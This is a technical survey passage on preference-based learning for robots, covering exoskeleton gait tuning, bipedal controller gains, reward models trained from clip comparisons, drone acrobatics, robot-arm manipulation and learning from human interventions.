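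Atalante also has relatively little to learn, because it already has a controller that makes it walk and a library of precomputed gaits that differ in features such as step length. The wearer's answers are needed only to select a good gait, so the robot needs no reinforcement learning between questions.

### Finding a comfortable step length

At the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, introduced an algorithm called CoSpar. They first used it on the physical Atalante to choose among 15 step lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres:

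1. CoSpar models the utility of the step lengths as a Gaussian process.
2. It draws one random utility function from the current estimate, and the exoskeleton walks with the step length that this function ranks highest.
3. The wearer walks for as long as they like, then says whether the gait was better or worse than the previous one. They can also answer "no preference", which adds nothing to the data.
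4. The wearer may suggest a change, such as a step 1 or 2 centimetres longer. CoSpar records this as if the wearer had compared the two gaits and preferred the suggested one.
5. CoSpar updates the estimate and returns to step 2.

The random draw in step 2 is called Thompson sampling. It tries each gait about as often as that gait is likely to be the best. Suppose gait A has an estimated utility of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and gait B has 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the estimates are independent, B's drawn utility is higher than A's 35% of the time, so the wearer will sometimes try B. If later answers leave B's estimate at 0.8 but reduce its standard deviation to 0.1, that falls to 8%. The search therefore tries uncertain gaits early on and settles on good ones later.

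In CoSpar, wearers compare each new gait with the previous one instead of the best so far because they had difficulty remembering more than two gaits. The drawback is that they may prefer a new gait to a poor previous one even if the new gait isn't good.

Suggestions give CoSpar more information per trial, but wearers suggest gaits they have not yet felt. In simulations with scripted answers, suggestions sped up learning in every setting that Tucker and colleagues tested. But the script computed its suggestions from the slope of the true utility, which a person cannot do, so suggestions from real wearers may help less.

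Three able-bodied people each tried 20 gaits. They then walked with three step lengths in random order and ranked them blind. Of these step lengths, one had the highest estimated utility, one an average value and one the lowest. All three people ranked them as CoSpar had predicted, which would happen by chance once in 216 times. Because the three gaits had very different estimated utilities, the test shows that CoSpar could distinguish good gaits from poor ones, but not that it had found anyone's best. One wearer also tuned step length with step duration, and then with step width, and the blind rankings again agreed with the estimates.

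### Searching along one line at a time

CoSpar recalculates the utility of every gait after every answer, which soon becomes impractical as the number of parameters grows. Ten values for each of six parameters give a million gaits, and the table of correlations between them has a trillion entries. Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020) avoided this with an algorithm called LineCoSpar, described in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*.

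In each round, LineCoSpar takes the gait with the highest estimated utility and draws a line through it in a random direction. Moving along the line might lengthen the step, shorten its duration and tilt the pelvis at once. LineCoSpar estimates utilities only for evenly spaced gaits on this line and for gaits that already have feedback, then chooses among them by Thompson sampling. The number of gaits to consider grows by at most two per round, however many parameters there are. The method is especially efficient when parameters are linked, for instance if people who like short steps also like quick ones.

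Six able-bodied people who had never worn an exoskeleton used LineCoSpar on the physical Atalante to tune step length, duration, width and height, and pelvis roll and pitch. After an hour of setup, each person tried 30 gaits in about an hour. They then compared the estimated best gait with four random ones, without knowing that the learning phase had ended. Four wearers preferred the estimated best gait every time, one preferred it three times out of four, and one only once.

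In total, wearers preferred the estimated best gait in 20 of 24 comparisons, where chance would give 12. However, random gaits are a weak baseline, and the wearer who preferred the estimated best gait only once gained little from the 30 trials. Four comparisons are too few to tell whether that wearer answered inconsistently or the estimate was wrong.

Tucker and colleagues also looked for a measure that could have predicted the wearers' answers. One measure gives a higher score to walking in which the body stays balanced over the feet, and an opposing one to walking in which the body tips forward into the next step. The balance measure predicted every comparison by one wearer. The tipping measure predicted only 12.5% of that wearer's comparisons, but every comparison by two others. The researchers conclude that probably no single measure captures everyone's preferences, which is a good reason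 to ask each wearer instead of optimising one measure for all of them.

### Mapping preferences while avoiding the worst gaits

CoSpar and LineCoSpar concentrate on gaits that the wearer is likely to prefer, so they learn little about the rest. In *ROIAL*, Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020) wanted to map the wearer's preferences across the whole range of gaits, which could help engineers understand why people like some gaits and not others. But exploring the whole range exposes the wearer to gaits that feel unsafe.

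ROIAL therefore asks for a label after each gait as well as an optional comparison with the previous one. The labels are "very bad", "bad", "neutral" and "good", and "very bad" means that the wearer felt unsafe or so uncomfortable that they never want to repeat the gait. One of four labels carries up to two bits of information, twice as much as a comparison. The algorithm treats a gait a as acceptable if

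$$\hat f(a) + \lambda\,\hat\sigma(a) > b_1$$

where f̂ is the gait's estimated utility, σ̂ the standard deviation of that estimate and b₁ the boundary between "very bad" and "bad". The constant λ sets how cautious the method is. From the acceptable gaits in a random sample of 500, ROIAL picks the one with the highest expected information gain.

With λ = 0.45, the value used in the experiment, ROIAL can try a gait whose estimated utility is below the boundary if the estimate is uncertain enough. Suppose the boundary is 0 and a gait's estimated utility is −0.2. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the left side equals 0.025, so the wearer may still have to try the gait. If answers about similar gaits reduce the standard deviation to 0.3, the left side falls to −0.065 and ROIAL avoids the gait. A negative λ would require the estimate to be clearly above the boundary.

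Li and colleagues accept an occasional very bad gait because they consider it tolerable here, whereas safe-exploration methods treat such trials as catastrophic and must avoid them completely. But their simulations suggest that ROIAL could be more cautious with little loss of predictive accuracy. With λ = −0.45, it predicted scripted answers about acceptable gaits roughly as well as with no restriction, and it tried fewer very bad gaits.

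Three people without disabilities each walked with 30 gaits in Atalante to build a map of their preferences and 10 more to test it. Four parameters gave 1,750 possible gaits, so each map used less than 2% of them. Most predicted labels were within one category of the wearer's own, but this is a lenient test, since always predicting "neutral" would be within one category of everything except "very bad". According to the maps, all three wearers strongly disliked gaits with the least pelvis roll and pitch, but they disagreed about step length and duration.

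### Judging a walking robot from outside

Besides exoskeletons, the Caltech group tuned two-legged robots. *Preference-Based Learning for User-Guided HZD Gait Generation on Bipedal Walking Robots* (Tucker, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues, 2020) used AMBER-3M, which walks on a treadmill. In each round, a program computed two gaits from parameters such as forward speed and foot clearance, and an operator compared them by watching the physical robot walk. The operator looked first at whether the robot could walk at all, then at how well it coped with disturbances, whether it made harsh noises and how natural it looked.

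In *Learning Controller Gains on Bipedal Walking Robots via User Preferences* (2021), Csomay-Shanklin, Tucker and colleagues kept the planned gaits and tuned the controller's gains, which affect how strongly it corrects deviations from the plan. They used AMBER-3M and Cassie, a more complex robot that walks freely in three dimensions.

| Robot | What changed between runs | Parameters | Rounds | Early runs |
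|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER-3M, rigid feet | Gait | 5 | 30 | Soon walked, but followed the planned gait poorly |
| AMBER-3M, spring feet | Gait | 5 | 50 | Many could not walk |
| AMBER-3M | Controller gains | 6 | 50 | None walked unassisted |
| Cassie | Controller gains | 12 | 100 | Wandered, with rapidly fluctuating motor torques |

All of these experiments ended with stable walking. On Cassie, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues ran the two-hour procedure once with an expert observer and once with an inexperienced one. Both times, the learned gains produced the walking that the observer liked best. An expert had chosen the ranges for the 12 gains and fixed all the others, so the inexperienced observer had a lot of help. The group's claim that comparisons save time is plausible, but these experiments did not test it, because neither paper compared the method with an expert tuning the same robot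 by hand.

Judging a gait from outside has some advantages. An observer can push the robot to test its balance and watch a video before answering, as AMBER-3M's operator sometimes did, and nobody is inside the machine if a gait fails. Someone watching a person walk in Atalante could judge how smooth the gait looked but might miss pressure, jolts or a loss of balance that the wearer can feel. However, a wearer gets tired and adapts to the device.

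Instruments could measure much of what the observers looked for, such as noise, drift and how closely the joints followed the planned gait. An engineer could combine those measurements into a reward, although the weights would be hard to choose. Comfort has no such measurements, so the case for comparisons is stronger with Atalante than with Cassie.

### Assistance at the ankle, hip and elbow

Many lighter exoskeletons add torque at a joint while the wearer walks under their own power, and the parameters to tune are the strength and timing of that torque. Because the wearer is exerting themselves, each extra question also requires more effort. In *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025), people walked for ten minutes to get used to a hip exoskeleton and then compared 12 pairs of torque profiles. They reported each answer while walking without assistance. A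 pilot study helped the researchers choose a procedure that avoided fatigue and kept people from forgetting the options.

In *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tuned six parameters of a 3.8-kilogram hip exoskeleton in 20 rounds. In each round the wearer compared two settings. The program favoured regions of high estimated utility when it generated new candidates. The researchers reported 90.7% accuracy in validation and tested the resulting assistance on a treadmill and outdoors.

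The exoskeleton settings a person prefers may depend on walking speed. Baek and colleagues had six people try 101 torque profiles from an ankle exoskeleton at each of three walking speeds, from 1.0 to 1.5 metres per second. As people walked faster, they tended to prefer stronger torque that peaked earlier in the step. A wearer's preference maps were also more alike at neighbouring speeds than at speeds further apart.

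The researchers used this similarity to ask fewer questions. They added walking speed as an input to the Gaussian process, so an answer at one speed also affected the estimates at nearby speeds. With five profiles per speed, the estimated maps had an average correlation of 0.72 with maps based on all the data, compared with 0.64 when the program learned each speed separately. Separate learning would have needed about eight profiles per speed to do as well.

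The benefit depends on preferences changing gradually from one condition to the next. In simulations where preferences in different conditions were mostly unrelated, sharing answers made the estimates worse. In a second study with an elbow exoskeleton, where the weight lifted and prior exercise varied, sharing reduced the number of profiles needed by only about a sixth. With 16 or more profiles per condition, it slightly worsened the maps. Baek and colleagues analysed recorded answers in both studies, so they have not yet shown that sharing would lead a wearer to a better setting during a live session.

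### Repeatability and energy use

A preferred setting is more useful if the wearer still prefers it the next day, but the Caltech exoskeleton studies did not test this. CoSpar's and LineCoSpar's validation trials came straight after the learning trials, so they tested only whether a preference lasted through a session. Tucker and colleagues acknowledge that preferences may change over time. Experience could be one reason, since in ROIAL's results step duration and pelvis roll seemed to matter most to the two experienced wearers, while pelvis pitch seemed to matter most to the newcomer. With only three wearers, though, these could simply be differences in taste.

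Baek and colleagues did not have wearers repeat a whole set of profiles under the same conditions either, so nobody knows how closely two maps for one person would match if nothing had changed. The ankle results are still good evidence that speed matters, because the order of speeds was random and inconsistent answers alone would not make maps for distant speeds less alike than maps for neighbouring speeds. The elbow study is harder to interpret because the researchers always tested the conditions with the most prior exercise last, to keep fatigue from carrying over. A gradual drift in preferences during the session could therefore look like an effect of exercise.

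Preferences sometimes agree with energy use. According to *Characterizing the relationship between peak assistance torque and metabolic cost reduction*, people running with ankle exoskeletons used less energy as peak torque rose, up to their preferred limit of 0.8 newton-metres per kilogram of body mass. The savings were levelling off by then, but energy use alone was no reason to stop there.

Liu and colleagues report that the hip settings wearers preferred lowered energy use by 14.5% to 15.4% compared with unassisted walking. So the device helped, but a less comfortable setting might have saved as much energy or more. With Atalante, Tucker and colleagues measured wearers' energy use while tuning the gait and found that it gave no indication of their preferences.

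Even for a robot without a wearer, ratings only partly matched energy efficiency. Mechanical cost of transport measures the energy needed to move a given weight over a given distance. On rigid feet, AMBER-3M's top-rated gait had a value of 0.26 and its lowest-rated gait 0.74, but a gait with a middling rating had the highest of the three, at 0.95.

### Tuning a controller or learning a policy

Choosing a gait parameter, such as step length, or a controller gain can count as learning a policy, because it changes how the robot turns what it senses into actions. There can also be many options. Cassie's 12 gains, with eight values each, allow about 69 billion combinations, nearly half the number of policies possible for the e-puck. But all of Cassie's candidates used a controller that engineers had designed for walking, whereas the e-puck's policies included every possible assignment of actions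 to states.

A mistaken answer may lead to an uncomfortable gait, but it cannot produce arbitrary movements, because an optimiser computes each of Atalante's gaits under constraints that keep the walking pattern repeating after the jolt of every footfall. If the exoskeleton follows the gait closely, theory predicts stable walking whichever gait the wearer prefers.

This guarantee holds only to the extent that the model matches the robot. When Tucker and colleagues fitted AMBER-3M with spring feet, they deliberately kept computing gaits for rigid feet, and many of the early gaits could not walk. Poor gains can also make a sound gait fail, as they did in the first runs of the gain-tuning experiment on AMBER-3M. In both cases, the operator's answers led to settings that worked on the robot. Comparisons can therefore correct for an inaccurate model, at least when some of the available settings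 work.

These methods cannot produce a behaviour outside the controller's range. All of Atalante's gaits are flat-footed, so a wearer who would prefer to roll from heel to toe cannot get that gait. The limits set on each parameter can also exclude the gait a wearer would like best. With LineCoSpar, step length could vary from 8 to 18 centimetres, and the estimated best was 8.35 for one wearer and 17.7 for another. Either of them might have preferred a step outside that range. Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that such limits must be fixed in advance, and they suggest shifting them in response to the person's answers.

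## Training neural-network policies from comparisons

The exoskeletons and walking robots started with controllers that engineers had built for walking, but a neural-network policy usually starts with random weights and has to learn the whole movement. Even the small network that Merk and colleagues trained to fly a drone has about 20,000 weights. A few dozen comparisons can't determine that many weights directly, so the standard method uses the comparisons to train a reward model, which the policy can practise against for as long as necessary.

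### From an answer about a clip to a reward for each step

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, three processes run at the same time. The first runs the policy and trains it to increase the reward predicted by a reward model. The second takes pairs of one- to two-second clips from the policy's runs and shows them to a person to compare. The third trains the reward model on all the comparisons so far, and the policy then trains on the updated predictions.

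The reward model r̂ predicts a reward for each time step from the robot's observation o and action a. The sum over a clip takes the place of the utility in the Bradley-Terry model:

$$R_i = \sum_t \hat r(o_t^i, a_t^i)$$

Training then minimises the logistic loss over all the comparisons:

$$L = -\sum \big[\mu \ln P(1 \succ 2) + (1-\mu)\ln P(2 \succ 1)\big]$$

where P(1 ≻ 2) is the Bradley-Terry probability that the person prefers clip 1, and μ is 1 if they did prefer it, 0 if they preferred clip 2 and 1/2 if they called a tie. Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 2 for clip 1 and 1 for clip 2, so that P(1 ≻ 2) is 0.73. If the person prefers clip 1, the loss is 0.31. If they prefer clip 2, it is 1.31, and training changes the network more.

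People compare whole clips, but the policy needs a reward for each step. The loss depends only on each clip's total predicted reward, so a comparison pushes up the predicted reward of every step in the preferred clip by the same amount, including steps that did not affect the choice. The model can learn which steps mattered only from many comparisons in which the same steps appear alongside different ones.

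Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on random resamples of the answers and averaged their predictions. For each model, they held back about 37% of the comparisons to check that it wasn't memorising answers. They showed the person the pairs on which the models disagreed most. This is a crude substitute for the selection rules described earlier, and on some tasks it made learning worse.

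### The 2017 experiments and PEBBLE

On eight simulated robot tasks, the 2017 method learned from 700 human comparisons. Contractors read one or two sentences about the task and then took three to five seconds per comparison, so 700 comparisons took 35 to 58 minutes. Christiano and colleagues estimated that they used about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues but less than ten times as much human time, because their clips were short.

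People saw less than 1% of what the policy did, which is an advantage in a simulator. A physical robot would still have to perform the rest.

Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel introduced PEBBLE in 2021. It keeps old runs in memory and learns from them repeatedly, whereas the 2017 policies for simulated robots learned from fresh runs and then discarded them. The stored rewards go out of date whenever the reward model changes, so PEBBLE recalculates them after each update. It also lets the robot explore without any feedback before the first question. During this stage, the robot earns a reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited, so the first clips show a range of behaviour instead of near-identical twitching.

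PEBBLE's experiments were also simulated. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) follows PEBBLE's schedule for robot-arm tasks of 50 comparisons every 5,000 time steps, for a total of 5,000 comparisons over 500,000 steps. Walking tasks needed 500 or 1,000. A script made these comparisons using the simulator's true reward. At the contractors' pace in 2017, a person would need four to seven hours to make 5,000 comparisons.

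### Teaching a drone to fly loops

Merk and colleagues at the University of Zurich applied the method to a quadrotor in a study released in 2025 and revised in 2026. Their policy receives 19 numbers, including the drone's position, speed and orientation, and outputs the total thrust and three rotation rates. Loops are hard to discover by trial and error, and many training runs never got past an initial half-flip.

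Their method, Reward Ensemble under Confidence (REC), uses five reward networks. The average of their predictions is the estimated reward at a time step, and their standard deviation shows how uncertain the estimate is. Summed over a clip, these give a mean m and a standard deviation s, and the probability that the judge prefers clip 1 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1-m_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right)$$

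where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. A clip of 1.25 seconds has about 62 steps at fifty steps a second. Suppose clip 1 has a total that is 0.5 higher. If the networks' standard deviation is 0.05 at each step, the target value in the Zurich settings, REC gives clip 1 an 82% chance of winning. If it is 0.2, the chance is only 59%. An unexpected answer therefore changes the networks less where they were already unsure.

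The formula assumes that errors at different time steps are independent, which is doubtful. A network that overrates a posture will overrate it for many steps in a row, so the true uncertainty about a clip is probably larger than REC estimates.

REC also adds a random bonus to the reward wherever the networks disagree, which steers the policy towards unfamiliar behaviour that the judge can assess. Before each retraining, REC resets the network that predicted the newest answers worst.

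Merk and colleagues first tested REC with 1,000 answers from a script that preferred whichever clip scored higher under their hand-written reward. They trained each version three times and scored the policies under that same reward:

| Training signal | Average best score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward itself | 432 | 191 |
| Comparisons, standard method | 239 | 158 |
| With uncertainty in the loss | 281 | 187 |
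| With the bonus as well | 154 | 174 |
| With resetting as well (full REC) | 382 | 81 |

REC reached 88% of the hand-written reward's score, and the standard method reached 55%. The effects of REC's individual parts are harder to assess. Merk and colleagues credit the new loss and the bonus with the largest gains, but on the drone the bonus lowered the score until they added resetting. Each version had only three training runs and the standard deviations were large, so even the ranking of the versions is uncertain.

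The 88% is also weak evidence of how good the loops looked, because it measures how well REC recovers a known formula, the hand-written reward, from comparisons. The study's 2025 version, *Learning Real-World Acrobatic Flight from Human Preferences*, called this reward the "ground truth" at one point, but the human judge agreed with it on only 60.7% of pairs, excluding ties.

The human judge gave 1,000 usable answers, including 76 ties. Merk and colleagues replaced another 64 pairs because the judge couldn't tell which clip was better. The judge also chose which saved version of the policy to fly, since there was no trusted score for choosing one.

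The human-trained policy flew loops on the physical drone, and so did the policy trained on the hand-written reward and the two trained on scripted answers, one with the standard method and one with REC. Flying a loop on hardware therefore didn't require REC or a human judge. The researchers don't report how many flights they attempted. Nobody compared the four policies' real flights, so it is unknown whether the human-trained policy's flights looked better.

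A vertical figure-8 is better evidence for the value of human comparisons. Merk and colleagues trained a policy for this maneuver from human answers alone, with the same settings and without writing a reward for it, and the drone flew it successfully. They suggest that non-experts could specify new maneuvers this way. That is plausible, but the study had a single judge and didn't test the idea.

A person judging clips also can't see the drone's commands or energy use, which matter on hardware. The hand-written reward penalised jerky commands to protect the drone, but if two loops look the same on screen, the comparisons don't train the policy to fly the one that strains the motors less.

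### Correcting a rough reward

A person often knows something about the task before the first comparison. To pick up an object, for example, the hand has to approach it. Cao and colleagues keep this knowledge as a fixed prior reward r⁰ and train a network to predict only a correction r′:

$$\hat r(s,a) = r^0(s,a) + r'\big(s,a,r^0(s,a)\big)$$

The correction trains on the same logistic loss as before, applied to the sum. The prior can be a simple formula, code written by a language model or a reward inferred from demonstrations. In their pick-and-reach task, the prior was just the negative distance from the hand to the object. This prior alone doesn't reward carrying the object anywhere, but it brings the hand to the object early in training, so the clips soon show something worth comparing.

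Cao and colleagues scale the prior to a standard deviation of about 1 and keep the correction between −1 and 1, so the correction can reverse the order of two states only if their prior rewards differ by less than 2. This was enough to cope with some very bad priors. In one simulated test, the team reversed the sign of a useful prior, and the policy still reached a 100% success rate because the network learned that low prior values went with preferred behaviour.

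The prior saved many comparisons in simulation. When the script gave 5 answers instead of 50 every 5,000 steps, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%, while the versions that used a simple formula or a language model's code as the prior stayed at 85% or more. The prior also gave limited protection against wrong answers. On a button-pressing task with 10% wrong answers, a comparison method without a prior succeeded 16% of the time, against 98.8% with the simple formula. With 15% wrong answers, these rates fell to 2.3% and 46%.

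Five volunteers also gave 400 answers on a simulated window-opening task, and the version with a prior again learned faster. The volunteers were asked to judge for themselves, but the screen showed each clip's total reward as a "soft reference", a hint that real users wouldn't have.

For the hardware test, the policies trained in a simulator with scripted answers and then ran on a physical Franka arm:

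| Task | Simulated training steps | PEBBLE | With a prior reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 50,000 | 33.3% | 45% |
| Reach | 150,000 | 95% | 100% |
| Push | 600,000 | 50% | 70% |
| Push | 800,000 | 90% | 95% |
| Pick-and-reach | 600,000 | 0% | 85% |
| Pick-and-reach | 800,000 | 0% | 95% |

On the easier tasks, the prior mainly sped up learning. On pick-and-reach, PEBBLE never succeeded without it. That result is the strongest evidence for the method, although the comparison isn't quite even, because the prior encoded that the hand should approach the object and PEBBLE had no such information.

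Fifty answers every 5,000 steps adds up to 6,000 comparisons by step 600,000. Even at three seconds per answer, a person would have needed five hours to give them, so the arm's success doesn't show that a person could have taught it. The low-feedback results come only from simulation.

### Reusing answers from earlier tasks

People's preferences also overlap between tasks. Someone who likes direct, steady movements when a robot lifts a cube will probably like them when it stacks cubes. *PrefO2O* uses this overlap to train a policy for a new task without asking anyone about it. The method still needs people's answers about earlier tasks, and people gave 100 for each. For cube stacking, the default earlier tasks were lifting an object and placing one in a container.

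One network turns each run into a short list of numbers. The difference between two runs' lists represents how the runs differ, such as one approaching the object more directly. A second network learns to compress these differences so that they look similar across tasks but still indicate which run people preferred.

On the new task, the program matches each unjudged pair of runs with judged pairs from the earlier tasks. It uses optimal transport, a method for matching two sets of points with the least total mismatch. Here, two points match well if they have similar distances to the other points in their own sets. The program then predicts the missing answer by adding up the weights of the matched pairs that favor each answer. If three judged pairs match with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and people preferred the first run in all but the last, the new pair gets the answer "first" with a confidence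 of 0.9. The program lowers this confidence if the new pair looks unlike anything in the earlier tasks. PEBBLE's training loop then uses the predicted answers as if a person had given them.

PEARL, the method that did much worse on the physical arm, also transfers old answers, but it matches runs by their raw states and actions without first learning a common description. The hardware test therefore shows that the learned description helps, but it doesn't show how transferred answers compare with fresh ones.

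Only the simulated experiments address that question. In them, *PrefO2O* matched or beat a method that received correct answers about the new task from a script. It also beat one that received 100 human answers, but that method was designed for about ten thousand answers from earlier tasks and had only a few hundred here. When the earlier tasks used a different robot, *PrefO2O* lost 5 to 15 percentage points. It can't transfer a preference that never came up in the earlier tasks, such as handling a glass gently when none of those tasks involved anything fragile.

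### Forgetting the task while learning a style

Sometimes a robot can already do the task, and its user only wants it done differently. Continuing to train the existing reward model on a few new comparisons can degrade what it has already learned.

*FLoRA* (2025) shows that a reward model retrained on new preferences can stop rewarding the original task properly, a failure the paper calls catastrophic reward forgetting. In its test, a simulated robot closed a drawer, and a script gave 200 answers preferring runs that closed it from the right over runs that closed it from the left. With the retrained reward model, the policy learned to avoid the left side, but its overall performance dropped sharply.

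The comparisons help explain the failure. If both runs in a pair close the drawer, the answer contains no information about whether closing it matters. The model can fit all 200 answers perfectly with only a reward for being on the right, and nothing in the new data prevents it from losing the rest of what it had learned.

*FLoRA* adapts the reward model with a low-rank update. A layer of the network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W. Instead of changing every entry of W, a low-rank update adds the product of two narrow matrices:

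$$W' = W + BA$$

For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, W has 65,536 entries. If B has four columns and A has four rows, together they have only 2,048. With so few entries being adjusted, training on 200 answers is less likely to overwrite the original reward. It can still do so, since even a small update can affect the model's output in every state.

Cao and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained a reward model on demonstrations and then continued training it on comparisons. On the simulated button task, success stalled at 20%. When they froze the same model and trained a separate correction, success reached 100%. Both studies suggest limiting how much a few new comparisons can change an old reward model.

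### Comparisons for large pretrained policies

Vision-language-action policies are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Because they have learned from many robot demonstrations, they can often make a reasonable attempt at a new task. People can then compare attempts mainly on how well the robot does the task.

A single overall preference between two robot runs may not capture how they differ. In a toast-serving task from *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), one run might grab the toast with the gripper, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula but drops the toast. People may disagree about which run is better overall, or change their minds, even if they agree completely about the hygiene and the dropping.

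Torne and colleagues therefore let people compare runs on several qualities separately and describe those qualities in their own words. For the toast, annotators compared 295 pairs of runs and gave about five answers per pair, using 41 labels such as "speed" and "cleanliness". The reward model, built on a pretrained vision-language model, receives the label along with the video and predicts a score for that quality. It trains on the usual logistic loss, once for each label.

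The policy then learns by imitation instead of by searching for the highest reward:

1. The reward model scores every recorded run on every chosen quality.
2. The program adds these scores to the written instruction for that run, for example that the shorts should be folded with a speed of 1.2 and a smoothness of −0.8.
3. The policy learns to reproduce the run's actions when it receives that instruction.
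4. At test time, the user asks for high scores.

The policy learns from bad runs too, because they are labeled as bad. A user can also change the request later without retraining the policy. In one task, the same policy had to put a cube into whichever of three bowls the user asked for, and it succeeded in 81% of trials.

The judged runs took place on a physical Franka arm, and people watched them on video. Torne and colleagues started from π0.5, an openly available pretrained policy, and collected between 128 and 400 robot runs per task on top of any demonstrations. They tested each method 20 times per task:

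| Method | Setting a table | Serving toast | Folding shorts | Cube into bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the demonstrations | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |
| Imitating demonstrations and successful runs | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| One overall answer per pair | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| Separate answers for each quality | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

The version with one overall answer had far more pairs to learn from, so that both versions received a similar number of answers on most tasks. It still did no better on average than imitating successful runs. This is a poor result for ordinary comparisons on long tasks, though it comes from only one method of training the policy. The cube task also favours separate answers, because an overall preference can't express a request that changes from trial to trial.

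In a simulated task where a robot had to put two objects away in order, Torne and colleagues averaged the separate scores into one reward and used it to weight the training examples. Success fell from 84% to 18%. The policy apparently benefits from receiving the scores separately, not only from better answers, but the training method changed as well, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of separate scores.

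Each answer took about half as long when people judged a pair on several qualities, because they had to watch the pair only once. A pair with five answers still took nearly three times as long as a pair with one.

Other methods for pretrained policies require fewer comparisons from people. Torne and colleagues describe GRAPE, released in late 2024, which uses a vision-language model to evaluate individual steps of a task. They also cite *Robometer* (2026), which trains a general-purpose reward model on comparisons of robot runs. With this model, people could avoid having to judge each new task, but it produces a single progress score rather than separate scores for qualities such as care and cleanliness.

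### When the reward model is wrong

A reward model can predict people's answers well and still reward the wrong thing. Suppose that in every clip people have compared, the gripper was closed exactly when it had lifted the object. A model that gives 2 points for closing the gripper then fits the answers as well as one that gives 2 points for lifting, but it also gives the full reward for closing an empty gripper. The policy is likely to learn this shortcut during reinforcement learning because it is easier than lifting, and people may never have seen it in a clip.

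Testing the model on held-back comparisons won't reveal the mistake if those clips have the same coincidence. Such tests can also be misleading. In the simulated block-pushing study by Mattson, Aribandi and Brown, the model that ranked more pairs correctly produced the worse policy. In the simulated boat study, the boats stopped defending the island when the learned reward was weighted too heavily, even though the reward models were very accurate.

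Torne and colleagues found a misplaced reward on physical runs. In one table-setting example, the model trained on overall answers gave a large reward near the end of the run, when the robot wasn't completing any part of the task. The separate scores rose when the robot placed the plates, cup and cutlery. The example was chosen for illustration, but it fits the way the loss works, because an overall answer about a long run gives the model little information about which moment mattered.

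The most direct remedy is to keep asking for comparisons while the policy learns. Once the policy starts closing an empty gripper, the person can compare that with a real lift, and the answer distinguishes between the two explanations. Christiano and colleagues report that collecting answers during training improved performance and kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. But someone has to remain available throughout training.

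Training several reward models can also help find mistakes. Some may reward lifting the object and others what the gripper does, so if their scores for an empty gripper differ, that is a sign that the program should ask for a comparison. But models trained on the same answers can share the same mistake. REC's bonus also makes the policy seek out cases where the models' scores differ, so REC relies on a judge to correct the models soon afterwards.

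Torne and colleagues limit exploitation differently, by training the policy to copy recorded actions. Because the policy never searches freely for whatever scores highest, it has less opportunity to exploit errors in the reward model. However, if the reward model scores a bad run too highly, the policy will still learn to imitate that run when the user asks for a high score. Torne and colleagues also mention work by Hwang and colleagues (2026), in which people give a written reason with each answer. In the gripper example, a reason such as "it picked up the object" would settle the question without another comparison.

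### Which parts of the training used a physical robot

In most of these studies, the physical robot appeared only after the judging and training were over. Torne and colleagues are the exception.

| Study | Judged runs | Judge | Where the policy trained | Physical result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Simulated | People; scripts for comparison | Simulation | None |
| PEBBLE | Simulated | Script on the benchmark tasks | Simulation | None |
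| Merk and colleagues | Simulated | One person; a script for comparison | Simulation | Drone flew loops and a figure-8; no success rate reported |
| Cao and colleagues | Simulated | Script for the policies used on hardware | Simulation | Reach 100%, push 95%, pick-and-reach 95% |
| *PrefO2O* | Simulated runs of earlier tasks | People | Simulation | Stacking 7 of 10, placing 6 of 10 |
| Torne and colleagues | Physical, on video | People | On a computer, from recorded physical runs | 75% on average over four tasks |

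## Learning from interventions while the robot works

In Torne and colleagues' work, people trained a physical arm by comparing recordings after the runs were over. A person who intervenes while the robot is still working also provides a comparison, between their own action and the one the policy had proposed in the same state.

### From a takeover to a comparison

At each time step, the learning program logs the state s and the policy's proposed action a_r. If the person has taken over, it also logs their action a_h. The system in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025), which has no reward function, does this every 0.2 seconds. The Bradley-Terry model then applies as before, with a score f for single actions in place of the utility of a run:

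$$P(a_h \succ a_r \mid s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-[f(s,a_h)-f(s,a_r)]}}$$

Training minimises −ln P, the same logistic loss as for clips.

To train the policy directly, the program uses the logarithm of the probability the policy gives each action as that action's score. P then reduces to π(a_h)/(π(a_h) + π(a_r)). Suppose a drone's policy gives flying forward a probability of 60% and turning left 10%, and the person turns left. P is 0.14 and the loss is 1.95. If training changes the probabilities to 30% and 40%, the loss falls to 0.56. Only their ratio matters, so 3% and 4% would give the same loss and leave 93% for actions that nobody has judged. Direct methods therefore usually need an extra term to discourage the policy from shifting probability to those actions.

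The other route scores behaviour with a reward model and trains the policy on the predicted rewards. This can also change the policy's behaviour in states where nobody intervened, which spreads both the correction and the reward model's errors further.

When a person corrects the robot, imitation methods use only the person's action. HG-DAgger copies the corrections, and IWR copies the whole run but gives the corrections more weight. Both treat the correction as the right action, whereas learning from a comparison requires only that the correction be better than what the policy proposed. Even a clumsy correction can meet that requirement.

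The comparison assumes that the person's correction is better than the action the robot proposed, but the person usually sees what the robot has just done, not what it is about to do, and the robot never carries out the rejected proposal. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, argue that meaningful pairs from the same state are hard to collect because a robot cannot undo its movements. Their method labels individual steps instead of forming pairs. It marks the ten steps before each takeover as undesirable and all other steps, including the corrections, as desirable.

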